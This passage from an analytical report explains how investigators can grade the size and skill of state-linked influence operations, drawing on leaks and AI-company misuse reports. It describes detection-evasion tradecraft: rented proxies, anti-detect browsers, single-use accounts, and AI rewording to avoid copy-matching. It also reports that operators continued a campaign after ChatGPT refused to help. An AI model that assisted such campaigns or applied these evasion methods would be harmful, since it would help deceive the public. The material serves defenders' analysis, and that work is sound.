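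The second set of files, which covers later work, includes reports full of press coverage. In September 2025 a group of men left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The report on the operation ended with a long list of news articles about it. Another report credited more than 86 million views to a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a luxury flat in Dubai. The reports also listed fact-checks that debunked some of the agency's stories. Such reports show what the agency's paymasters liked to read, but they are weak evidence of how many people it employed or how well it spent its money.

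The sales material is even less reliable. In a video styled as a film trailer and apparently meant for potential partners, the agency advertised "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". An investigator who listed those numbers as the agency's infrastructure would be repeating its advertising.

Outsiders' estimates can in turn help the agency find work. Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude that analysts overestimated Doppelgänger's impact and that the agency exploited countermeasures against the campaign to strengthen its own position. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, similarly argued on a Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations is one reason so many contractors are in the business.

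It is also hard to tell whose resources the newer files describe, because many have no named author. A plan may have come from the agency, the presidential administration or somebody else. The Paris report mentions six operatives, and a Serbian court found that Russian intelligence structures had directed the three men it convicted. Counting those men as the agency's staff could overstate its size, because an intelligence service may have recruited them.

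Plans should be assessed separately from finished work. The file "Projects 2026" lists eight projects, only some of them under way. For one, an AI-driven knowledge base aimed at Germany, the file reports working servers and more than 200,000 pages, so the servers belong in an estimate of infrastructure. There is no public record that anyone carried out a plan to float 30 sex dolls down the Seine with a slogan against migrants, so the estimate should not include the dolls.

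### GoLaxy

The documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company behind AI-built operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong, also describe both existing and intended capabilities. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to the 399 pages, which he and Benson later released to the public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The pages describe what the company called a "Smart Propaganda System", which would collect posts from social platforms, build psychological profiles of individuals, and use generative AI to run fake personas suited to each target.

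GoLaxy employed nearly 1,000 people, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political and thought leaders.

Neither the number of profiles nor the workforce of 1,000 measures the size of an influence operation. A profile of a senator shows only that somebody collected data on the senator, which a small team with good software can do. GoLaxy was already selling software for monitoring public opinion in 2009, and *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) shows that its industry mainly serves customers inside China, including courts, hospitals and tax bureaus that want early warning of online criticism. An engineer who helps a hospital to find complaints would count towards the 1,000. That figure is therefore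 an upper limit on the number of staff who work on foreign influence, and the true number could be far lower.

Ohlberg also found signs in the documents of weakness at GoLaxy. The company seemed to have trouble creating fake personas on platforms such as Facebook, and its funding was limited. The fake accounts in its files were at an early stage, and fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing. To avoid detection, the company had each persona post from a single device with a stable internet address and within one time zone. This makes each persona more convincing, but running 10,000 of them takes much more work than running ten.

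Ohlberg is more cautious than Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson, who told The Record that AI-generated propaganda of this kind had already arrived. Her reading is safer for estimating resources because she checked the leak against company websites, media reports and procurement records. Admissions of weakness also tend to be more credible than boasts, as few companies invent their own failures. But an admission can still have a motive, since a manager who writes that a project lacks funds may be asking for more.

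Who pays GoLaxy remains uncertain. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson (2026) writes only that the company claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military bodies. Ohlberg found that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military clients, but that list is also the company's own claim. GoLaxy denied everything when The New York Times asked about the documents, and sections of its website began to disappear, including one on its government relationships. The deletions make the leak look more authentic, but they don't confirm any of its figures.

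On this evidence, GoLaxy rates as an "organization". Its chairman is also deputy director of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which gives GoLaxy access to state research. This link isn't enough for a "government" rating, because it doesn't show that GoLaxy can spend the state's money or command its officials.

### "Cyber special operations"

A person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports that described a programme with police powers. According to the reports, officers interrogated a young woman over a pro-Taiwan tweet. They also put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if local people had made them. A private agency with the same number of staff could not arrest anyone, so police powers justify a rating of "government" even before an investigator has counted the operators.

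Counting the staff is harder. According to a report that the user asked ChatGPT to help draft, the user's province had 300 operators, working on both Chinese and foreign platforms. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI does not state how many other provinces had teams or how large those teams were, and concludes that the programme had "at least hundreds" of staff.

Multiplying 300 by mainland China's 31 provincial-level divisions gives a force of 9,300, but other totals also fit the same reports. The table compares them.

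| Assumption about the other provinces | Total operators |
|---|---|
| Five have teams, with 40 people each | 500 |
| Two have teams, with 300 people each | 900 |
| Fifteen have teams, with 100 people each | 1,800 |
| All thirty have teams, with 300 people each | 9,300 |

If "equivalent" means equal in size, the mention of other provinces implies at least two more teams, for a minimum total of 900 operators. If it means teams with the same job, they could be much smaller. Guangdong has more than 30 times as many people as Tibet, and a province that proudly reports having 300 operators may be one of the larger or more enthusiastic ones. Multiplying 300 by the number of provinces would apply one unverified figure to 30 other provinces for which no figures are available.

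OpenAI's floor depends on much less. Even if the user had doubled the local figure to impress a superior, 150 people there and a few modest teams elsewhere would still add up to hundreds. Such a cautious estimate may be many times lower than the true total, so a defender shouldn't treat it as a best guess.

The reports describe thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and posts on more than 300 foreign platforms. But they count millions of posts on Chinese networks and only tens of thousands abroad. Much of the staff's time may therefore have gone into domestic work, and describing all 300 operators as a foreign influence team would be wrong.

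In one update the user recorded more than 50,000 posts by their unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or less than 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The number of posts is a poor check on the headcount. Divided among 300 people, it comes to about 167 each, which a determined person could write in two weeks. OpenAI doesn't say how long the unit took, or whether "unit" meant all 300.

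The programme may have run some of its AI tools itself. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The first two are Chinese language models, and the third recognises objects in images. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If the claim is true, the operators had AI tools that no company could take away by closing an account.

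In mid-October 2025, shortly before Sanae Takaichi became prime minister of Japan, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, accusations that she had far-right sympathies, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report to polish that was clearly about the same campaign, so the operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

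The refusal therefore left them without one supplier for about two weeks at most. They still had staff, accounts and other tools. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI was still finding the campaign's memes on new posts in November.

OpenAI could partly check the reports because they named a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". Its investigators found a small number of posts with the hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, mostly with no engagement. They also linked a claim about faking a dissident's death to obituaries and gravestone pictures that had spread online in August 2023. These matches make it more likely that the user was describing real operations, but they cannot confirm the figure of 300 operators, because two people could have made the gravestone pictures.

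### Hired firms and rented infrastructure

An operator can rent much of what these larger programmes built or employed. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir (2026), in *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, describe a criminal market that mostly serves fraudsters and spammers but will also supply influence operators. Its main products include:

- Residential proxies, which send an operator's traffic through the internet connections of ordinary homes, so that a platform sees what looks like a local user.
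- "Bulletproof" hosting, from companies that ignore requests from foreign police. A server often costs only a few dozen dollars a month.
- Anti-detect browsers, which let one person run many accounts while each appears to come from a different device.
- Ready-made accounts, likes, comments and mass text messages.
- Payment cards in other people's names, for buying services from legitimate companies.

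A mayoral candidate could rent 5,000 established accounts, proxies in every district of his city and a server for the month before the vote. He would need only a laptop of his own to run the network, though it may look like the work of a busy office. He would lose access to the accounts, proxies and server when the rental ended.

The number of accounts in a takedown is weak evidence of how many staff an operator has. Google and Meta regularly report removing thousands of fake accounts or channels, and Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir object that readers take such figures to mean that states can create accounts effortlessly. Somebody had to register or steal each account and make it look genuine, but that person may have been a criminal supplier who sold the same service to other customers.

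Company records can also mislead. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir mention that more than 11,000 Chinese companies were fraudulently registered at one British man's address. An analyst who found one of those companies behind a propaganda site would have learned nothing about its offices or staff. But a front company that does real business can indicate serious investment. The Iranian group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan set up two companies to obtain servers through a hosting reseller in Lithuania, and the companies also provided hosting to others.

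Doppelgänger shows how renting infrastructure can complicate estimates of an operator's funding. EU DisinfoLab (2024) reasonably inferred that its operators were well funded, because they survived sanctions and exposure and kept adopting new methods. But cheap rented infrastructure could also explain their persistence. The Social Design Agency rented servers through a network of bulletproof hosts, some of which used front companies in Europe to disguise their business. Thomas (2024), in *Russian influence operation Doppelganger linked to fringe advertising company*, found that the campaign had been operating on social media much like a scam. Scammers also return quickly after each takedown, because replacement sites and accounts are cheap. The campaign's persistence therefore shows that the agency could keep paying its suppliers, which may have taken much less money than building such a network.

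Shared suppliers can make separate operators look like one. In May 2026 Dutch authorities seized about 800 servers from the hosting company WorkTitans, and three Iranian espionage groups had been using them. An analyst who treated a shared server as proof of a shared owner would have mistaken the three groups for a single, much larger one.

Hired firms cause the same confusion about staff. An agency may have 200 employees but assign only six to a particular client's campaign. It may also pass work to other firms, as GoLaxy did by listing another company as its partner for creating virtual personas. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, citing Reuters, describe a company in the Philippines that ran an operation for the Chinese embassy. Some of its YouTube videos had hundreds of likes but no comments, a sign that someone had bought the likes. The embassy had state backing, the company had its own staff,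 and the seller of the likes may have known nothing about either. Each needs its own entry, as sponsors and agents do in STIX.

In an operator's entry, it helps to list separately what it owns, whom it hires and what it rents, with an estimated price for each. The resource level should then reflect the people and money the operator can direct, because these determine whether it can replace a supplier that disappears. In January 2026 Google and its partners took down IPIDEA, the largest illicit seller of residential proxies, which removed millions of devices from the market. A customer with money could switch to another seller the same week. The would-be mayor might not have had the money to switch, so he rates as an "individual" however many accounts he had rented.

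## Judging skill from the traces an operation leaves

A rater needs a list of steps to score the parts of an operator's skill separately, and the Online Operations Kill Chain is one such list. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, based it on the cases that Meta's investigators regularly handle, and it covers hacking and fraud as well as influence operations. Its ten phases are acquiring assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platforms' defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets and enabling longevity. An asset is anything the operator controls, from an email address to an office building. The model is called a chain because defenders who break one link can disrupt at least part of the operation.

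### A checklist for skill

Nimmo and Hutchins describe what operators do at each phase but do not grade it. The table adds three grades, which nobody has tested on independent raters. It combines the two kinds of engagement into one step, posting. It leaves out compromising assets because that means breaking into accounts, which the original STIX skill levels already fit.

| Step | Weak | Competent | Strong | Where it shows |
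|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring accounts | Opens a batch together, and loses them together | Keeps up a steady supply | Gains accounts with a real history, or real people who will post | Creation dates, sellers' records, payments |
| Disguising them | Gives them a borrowed photograph and no past, or makes obvious mistakes | Satisfies a casual reader | Satisfies somebody who checks | Profiles, old posts, denials by the people impersonated |
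| Choosing targets | Attacks whatever the sponsor dislikes | Follows the news and picks a suitable audience | Knows a community's quarrels and whom it trusts | Topics, timing, lists of targets |
| Planning | Has accounts copy each other at random | Divides the work and delivers it on time | Runs separate teams that cannot expose each other | Posting hours, internal reports |
| Testing | Repeats what has already failed | Compares versions and keeps what works | Holds small trials before the main campaign | Near-identical posts, changes after a removal |
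| Avoiding detection | Lets one discovered account lead to the rest | Makes the accounts hard to link | Stays unidentified even after platforms find the accounts | Technical records, time between launch and discovery |
| Posting | Leaves material where nobody is looking | Puts it before people likely to care | Gets trusted people to pass it on | Hashtags, replies, emails, bylines |
| Recovering after removal | Gives up, or returns with the same habits | Replaces its losses and corrects the mistake | Returns so changed that investigators struggle to make the connection | Accounts and websites before and after |

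Disguise and evasion are easy to confuse. Nimmo and Hutchins treat disguise as static, because the operator chooses a persona and then maintains it, while evasion is repeated work to get past a platform's defences. An operator who creates a convincing persona but runs it and forty others from the same phone is good at disguise and bad at evasion.

Analysts should grade posting by how the operation tried to reach an audience, and separately rate the size of the audience it reached. Nimmo and Hutchins call weak attempts "post and pray". The long-running Chinese operation Spamouflage often posted political videos without a hashtag or a mention of anyone who might watch them. Doppelgänger sometimes commented on the war in Ukraine under posts about sport or fashion. The Internet Research Agency did much better in 2020 with PeaceData, a fake news site. The agency advertised for freelance writers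 on job forums, approached others on LinkedIn, paid them through PayPal and asked them to share the site's articles with their own contacts.

Recovery can be quick without being skilled. When Twitter removed one Spamouflage persona, the operators acquired some existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account." By contrast, people linked to the Internet Research Agency set up in Ghana in 2020 with new premises and new infrastructure, and posed as a local charity. Nimmo and Hutchins count the Ghana effort as a new operation because the operators had changed most of their procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. A rater can use the same test to judge whether a recovery was strong.

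Analysts should read a blank in the checklist as "not seen" rather than "weak". Nimmo and Hutchins apply their model to three cases, and only Russian military intelligence's 2016 theft and leaking of Clinton campaign emails has entries in all ten phases. That case also had by far the best evidence, since US prosecutors had published details of servers and payments that normally stay private. PeaceData has no entry under testing, though its operators may well have tested something.

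### Scores for three operations

The table scores three operations. "Planned only" means the operators wrote about a step but investigators did not report seeing them carry it out.

| Step | Secondary Infektion | International Burke Institute | Data Center Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring accounts | competent | competent | not seen |
| Disguising them | weak | competent | competent |
| Choosing targets | competent | competent | competent |
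| Planning | competent | competent | competent |
| Testing | weak | not seen | planned only |
| Avoiding detection | strong | weak | weak |
| Posting | weak | competent | weak |
| Recovering after removal | weak | not seen | planned only |

### Secondary Infektion

Secondary Infektion is a Russian operation that began in January 2014 and went unexposed until Facebook found a small cluster of its accounts in May 2019. Researchers at Graphika, a company that maps social networks, traced much of the rest. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) counts at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms and forums. A typical story relied on a forged letter or screenshot that purported to reveal a scandal. In one story, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament supposedly begged an American ambassador to get Ukraine's president the Nobel Peace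 Prize.

The operators were very good at hiding. They usually created an account, posted once and abandoned it within the hour. One account on a German forum about China lasted seven minutes. Several platforms told Graphika that the operators had also concealed their technical traces consistently for years. They were still active in 2022, when they spread a false report that Ukraine's president had killed himself, according to Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information Operations Escalate in Ukraine War*. CTV News' *Pro-Russia online operatives falsely claimed Zelenskyy committed suicide, cybersecurity firm says* reported that even then Mandiant would only call the activity a "suspected Russian influence campaign".

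This secrecy kept the operators from building an audience. Each new account started with no followers and no history, so they had to find readers from scratch every time. Many Reddit communities automatically rejected their posts because the accounts were too new, so a simple age rule blocked operators whom investigators could not identify. The operators must have noticed the rejections, yet they kept posting in the same way, which is why they score "weak" on testing.

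The forgeries were poor as well. In a forged letter from Spain's foreign minister, the operators misspelt his name in the signature block. They attributed another letter to the head of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Jan-Olof Lind, but spelt his surname "Lindt". In one English headline, they called Islamic State "IG", its Russian initials.

Some of the operators' earlier work was better. A persona whom researchers call the Blue Man, after his blue-tinted picture of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, published at least 226 posts in fluent, sarcastic Russian, and readers replied to him. The operators gave up most of their other lasting personas in mid-2016, for unknown reasons. A rater who saw only the later accounts would conclude that the operators could not write a convincing character, although they had already done so, at least in Russian.

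The operators chose subjects competently. Their first attack on Turkey came about a week after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015. They also organised translations well enough for a forged document to appear in English, German and Russian within days. Four of their Twitter personas posted mostly from Monday to Friday, at times consistent with a working day in Moscow, although one claimed to live in Utah and later in Florida.

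Their choice of where to post was much worse. They put a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Sometimes they aimed at a likely audience by tagging politicians on Twitter or posting in Reddit's political communities, but hardly anybody responded.

Their one large success used different methods. In October 2019 they posted apparently genuine documents on trade talks between Britain and the United States. Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the British opposition, presented them in public shortly before a general election. Nimmo and colleagues think the social media posts probably did not lead to this directly, because the leak gained attention only after somebody emailed it to activists and Corbyn's party. The documents came from the hacked email account of Liam Fox, a former trade secretary, according to Recorded Future's *Operation Secondary Infektion Continues Targeting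 Democratic Institutions and Regional Geopolitics* (2021). It is not clear how the hackers' material reached the people who posted it, so a rater should not credit the forgers with the theft.

After Facebook discovered the operation, the operators cut their output and almost stopped posting in English, but they changed little else. In 2021 Recorded Future found them using at least two personas more than once, but otherwise described the operation as "consistent but stagnated". Returning with the same habits counts as weak recovery, and researchers used those habits to find the operation's new stories.

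The score also depends on which campaigns the rater counts as part of the operation. Recorded Future places Ghostwriter, a campaign that combined hacking with disinformation, in the same family as Secondary Infektion. The security firm FireEye considered them distinct, partly because Ghostwriter relied on developed personas and impersonated real people. If Recorded Future is right, the wider group behind both has skills that Secondary Infektion alone does not show.

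Nobody knows why the operators tolerated such small audiences for so long. Graphika suggests they may have had production quotas rather than engagement targets. In that case, their weak posting may reflect their managers' instructions more than their ability.

### The International Burke Institute

The operators of the International Burke Institute put their effort into looking respectable. They registered its website in February 2025 and by July 2026 claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Their "sovereignty" index, which favoured Russia, was a clever choice because it let them comment on any country in the news while appearing to report a measurement. One such commentary said that President Trump had arrived in Beijing with the world's top sovereignty score and then given away some of his country's autonomy.

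The disguise rates as competent because it would have satisfied a casual reader. The copied articles were mostly real scholarship, so a visitor who opened one would probably have found sensible work. But anyone who searched for a sentence from it could have found the original, as OpenAI did for 34 of the 36 articles it checked. The operators also listed a food scientist as a migration expert, with the same photograph that appeared on a 2017 speaker page about her. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia. If the operators recruited them, the disguise was better than it appears from the website.

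The operators were inconsistent about avoiding detection. They told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian from their social media comments, but they left the "Svetofor coalition" on the website, and the profile of their Telegram channel "American Observer" promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". OpenAI uncovered the wider operation by starting from the AI-written posts, so the operators would have been safer writing these themselves.

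The operators posted competently. One wrote in German for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked the German government and called for better relations with Russia. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts. The operators also replied to real writers on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute.

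The front looked highly skilled, but the operators made translation errors. A competent editor could have removed these in a few weeks and left the rest of the structure in place. A rater who looked only at the front or only at the errors would miss how easily the operators could have improved the operation.

### Data Center Bandwagon

In June 2026 OpenAI described a campaign it named Data Center Bandwagon. The users behind it were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills.

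They chose their subject with some care, working from a regional newspaper's reports on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power companies to be ready to supply electricity in future. The reports gave them a real local grievance and genuine articles to link to. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and prepared messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer speak about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this use of invented immigrants to steer an influencer was new.

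The users also had ChatGPT write and edit their work reports. One was a long study of Facebook, covering its groups, advertising, recommendations and systems for reporting abuse. It advised using believable everyday personas, regularly testing topics and formats, and taking precautions against losing accounts or revealing that they were linked. OpenAI saw this as a more sophisticated way of working.

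Plans like these are weaker evidence than finished work, and ChatGPT may have supplied part of the expertise. The study was about Facebook, but the posts OpenAI describes were on X, so their low engagement does not show that the Facebook plan failed. The team may never have tried the plan, or may have carried it out where OpenAI could not see it.

Their work on X was poor. Most of the posts drew little or no response. Few people who worry about their bills would search for #capacityauction, and #datacentersuccess was an odd choice for a campaign against data centres. The team was also bad at avoiding detection, since it discussed its precautions in accounts that an American company could read and close.

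OpenAI's report covers a separate campaign, Tech and Tariffs, whose users wrote in terms typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish where they worked. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users asked for cartoons criticising American tariffs and specified that these should show only President Trump, not Xi Jinping.

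The Tech and Tariffs accounts revealed their links to each other. A second set of accounts on X, which was spreading a false story that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, repeatedly reposted the first set's material. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. The Bandwagon team's report had warned against this kind of visible coordination, but nothing shows that the Tech and Tariffs users had read it, so a rater should not assume they knew to avoid it.

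### What a single score would hide

The median grade is "competent" for both the Burke Institute and Data Center Bandwagon, and between "weak" and "competent" for Secondary Infektion. A single score based on the median would put Secondary Infektion last, although its operators hid for five years and the other two teams were exposed through their own ChatGPT accounts.

Judging by overall impression can lead to the opposite result. In *Operation Secondary Infektion*, Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues (2019) concluded from the operation's size and complexity that a "persistent, sophisticated, and well-resourced actor" ran it, but noted that its impact was almost always low. On the translated skill scale, the operators would rate as expert at concealment and minimal at forgery. A defender given only one of these ratings would not learn that the operators are both hard to trace and easy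 to ignore.

The Burke Institute and Data Center Bandwagon have the same middle grade for different reasons. The institute's operators built a front that looked convincing at a glance but neglected the details. The Bandwagon team wrote detailed plans but posted badly. A defender would want to know whether the institute had hired an editor and whether the Bandwagon team had begun its work on Facebook.

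### Traces that are hard to fake

Traces that an operator can't easily buy or imitate are better evidence of skill. Persistence is one, although it shows organisation and money more than talent. An operator can't create a six-year record of work after the fact, but it can make a new project look old. The Burke Institute's operators did this by filling a site registered in 2025 with articles that were sometimes years older. Registration records and independent web archives are therefore more reliable evidence of a project's age than the dates on its pages.

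Adaptation is stronger evidence, because the operator has to notice a problem and work out a response. When Meta blocked Doppelgänger's first cloned news sites, its operators created hundreds of new web addresses that redirected people to the sites. They had also restricted the fake sites so that only people in the target country could open them, which made outside investigation harder. A rater should check that a change was a response to something defenders did. Graphika could not establish why Secondary Infektion moved to single-use accounts in 2016, though the move looks like a response to danger.

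Small local details are harder to fake than general knowledge, such as the fact that Swedes argue about immigration. Secondary Infektion's operators, for example, misspelled former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt's first name as "Karl" in a Swedish headline. Such mistakes are better evidence of an operator's skill level than their absence, because AI models can now correct spelling and grammar, which makes fluent language a much weaker sign of skill than it was. A rater can look instead for knowledge that isn't in the national news. An operator who knows about a dispute between two neighbouring villages over a bus shelter has probably done some research or has a contact there.

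Access to real outlets is also difficult to imitate, because an independent editor or writer has to agree. Russian military intelligence got articles by an invented journalist, Alice Donovan, onto genuine news sites by emailing them. After her exposure, the operators wrote to editors to insist she was innocent. But some apparent access is worthless as evidence of skill. Secondary Infektion's operators liked BuzzFeed's unmoderated community forum because anybody could post there and get a link beginning with "buzzfeed.com". They then wrote articles in other languages that attributed the story to BuzzFeed. A rater needs to check whether anybody at the outlet chose to publish the material. Even then, the choice may reflect the outlet's politics rather than the operators' skill. The Nobel Prize forgery reached the Russian state outlet Sputnik through a conspiracy website, and the editors of both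 needed little persuading to run it.

Other traces are weak evidence of skill because they are easy to produce. Large numbers of posts and platforms can overstate the effort involved. Secondary Infektion's 2,500 known pieces over six years, including translations and copies, average little more than one a day. Computer-generated profile photographs were once a novelty, but by April 2022 all four networks in Meta's latest round of removals used them. Operators can also buy accounts. In *#PuppetMaster*, Fulde-Hardy (2026) followed clues from accounts linked to Spamouflage to a seller of fake Facebook accounts that mainly used the name Salva Store.

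AI has made it even easier to produce material in volume. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* examined well-known operations, including Spamouflage and Doppelgänger, and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production while the quality of the material stayed low. A rater can note easily produced traces as facts about the operation, but they shouldn't raise the grade.

### Operations that nobody caught

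A serious objection to judging skill this way is that investigators mostly see operations that made mistakes, so their files will contain too many unskilled operators. The three cases fit this pattern. Facebook found a few of Secondary Infektion's accounts after five years, and the other two teams used ChatGPT for work that gave them away. A team that wrote its own posts, or used an open-weight model on its own computers, would not have appeared in OpenAI's reports.

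The distortion could be large. Suppose that 80 careless operators and 20 careful ones are at work, and that investigators catch half of the careless and one in twenty of the careful. Their files will then contain 40 careless operators and one careful one, so careful operators will make up about 2% of the files but 20% of the population. Investigators can't correct for this because nobody knows the true detection rates, so a statement that most influence operators are clumsy should be limited to those who were caught.

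The same problem exists within a single case. Graphika included only material that it could link to Secondary Infektion with high confidence, mainly through habits such as single-use accounts, forgeries and favourite forums. This was a sensible way to avoid blaming innocent people. But if the operators also did some work using personas built up over time and no forgeries, Graphika would have missed it, and the operators would look more repetitive than they were.

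The objection is weaker when applied to the grade of a particular operator. Getting caught is evidence of how well an operator avoids detection, but much weaker evidence of how well it plans or chooses targets. Secondary Infektion is also a rare case where Graphika could go back and examine what the operators had posted before anybody noticed them. Almost none of it had found an audience. One case can't show that other hidden operations fail too, but it shows that an operator can hide well and still be bad at persuasion.

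Hiding and persuading also conflict to some extent. People follow sources they recognise, so an operator who wants a large audience usually needs long-lasting accounts or outlets, which give investigators time to look. The undetected operations are therefore more likely to be small and closely targeted, like the retired journalist with his forty readers, than enormous networks.

Some cases reach investigators by other routes, such as a leak, a police seizure, a tip from a former employee or the exposure of a supplier. These cases are a useful check because they depend less on mistakes in the campaign itself. The GoLaxy leak, for example, showed that the company had trouble creating personas on Facebook, which gives little reason to think that undetected operators are highly skilled. But a leak is still a security failure, so these cases are not a random sample either. Recording how each operation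 was found and how long it had been running would help investigators compare the grades of operators found in different ways.

Public reports may have the opposite bias, because a team that removes 200 crude networks and one elaborate fake institute will probably write about the institute. Readers could then overestimate the usual level of skill, even while anyone working from the investigators' own files would underestimate it.

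Operators can exploit people's fear of undetected operations. In 2018, after losing about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency announced that those accounts were only a small part of its network and that it had already decided the result. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "perception hacking", and most people who noticed the claim laughed at it. A rater can mark a step "not seen" to allow for undetected work, but an operator's boast is no reason to grade that step.

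## Correcting the rating for work done by AI

The grades for an operation's steps measure the combined work of people and software. To judge the people, a rater has to estimate what they could have done without the software.

### Uplift

Uplift compares what an operator can do with AI to what the same operator could do without it, so equally good work can involve very different amounts of uplift. Suppose a translation agency with 30 staff and a student who speaks one language both use a model to publish a propaganda bulletin in ten languages every morning. The two bulletins may be equally good, but the student has much more uplift, because the agency could have published its bulletin without the model, at greater cost, while the student could have managed only one language.

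Without AI, an operator might hire writers, copy other people's articles or publish less. The rater should compare the operation with whichever of these is most likely.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. It introduces these measures for hacking, but they adapt easily to influence work. Speed is how quickly an operator gets from an idea to finished material. Explosive Media, which makes Lego-style videos mocking the US president and has the Iranian regime as a customer, needs about 24 hours to make a two-minute video, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). Scale is how much an operator produces and for how many audiences. One Kenyan operator had Claude write political posts in batches of 50. Depth is how far an operator can take a task. A network aligned with the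 People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

None of these figures measures uplift yet, because there is no figure for the same operator without AI to compare it with. Anthropic also describes uplift as the extra harm that AI causes. For influence operations, extra capability is easier to estimate than extra harm, because investigators know so little about the operations' effects.

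### Signals that AI weakens

The table lists five traces that used to suggest a large or skilled team, with something a rater can check instead.

| Trace | What it used to suggest | What AI changes | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | Native speakers or trained linguists | A model corrects the grammar and imitates a local style | Whether the details are right for the place |
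| Volume | A large staff | One script can request thousands of articles | Who chose to pass the material on |
| Number of languages | Translators for each language | A model translates into all of them | Whether anybody deals with readers and editors in those languages |
| Custom software | Programmers | A model writes the code | Whether the operator had to solve a problem that the model could not |
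| Planning documents | Experienced managers | A model drafts manuals, schedules and job descriptions | Whether anybody followed the plan |

The number of languages an operation uses is now weak evidence of its skill and resources. The operators of the Iranian state-aligned accounts used Claude to turn official bulletins into material in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to cover 20 languages. Software has also become weak evidence in neighbouring fields. Anthropic found that a single consultant for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to engineer a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks.

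Repeated text is also less useful as a clue than it was. People who write propaganda by hand save time by pasting the same message into many accounts, and investigators find networks by looking for the copies. A model can word each post differently with no extra effort. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation of Telegram for testing detection methods, makes the same point about accounts that work together to push one message into a trending topic. It also cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against bots run by language models. A rater who finds no copied text should therefore no longer credit the operator with taking care to avoid it.

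Posting hours can mislead for a similar reason. Secondary Infektion's personas posted during roughly Moscow office hours, but the Bangladeshi operator's second script uploaded videos on a schedule set a month ahead, so the upload times didn't show when he was working.

Recorded Future concludes that AI very likely accelerated what Iran was already doing in 2026 and did not create new capabilities. In influence work, it saw faster production, more polished images and sound, and wider cultural reach. Raters used to count most of these qualities as evidence of a capable team.

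### Signals that AI leaves

An operator still can't obtain an audience, a broadcaster or a reputation by prompting a model. Most of the influence content Anthropic discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest genuine reach came when state media distributed the material by FM, satellite and shortwave radio or global television. One employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude for screen captions, short headlines and voiceover scripts, and at least one piece went on air. Few people could have put those captions on television, even though anybody could have had a model write them.

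The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had this kind of access. His material went out on Radio Lengo Songo, a station created and funded by the Wagner Group, according to All Eyes on Wagner. It also reached the national broadcaster, because the operators secured airtime by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. An operator needs an institution behind it to make such an offer.

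Established audiences are similarly hard to produce. Recorded Future cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysis of Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-made memes and drew nearly a billion views in 50 days. A stranger who posted the same memes from a new account would probably have had a much smaller audience.

Aged accounts are weaker evidence because operators can buy them, and software can do some of the ageing, as the Malaysian platform's software did by "warming up" new accounts before use. An old account suggests patience or money more than skill. Money remains a good signal when it pays for something other than content. In Iran, a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult") used dozens of activists in several provinces and paid for promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels. Using AI to write all its posts would not have reduced the cost of that promotion.

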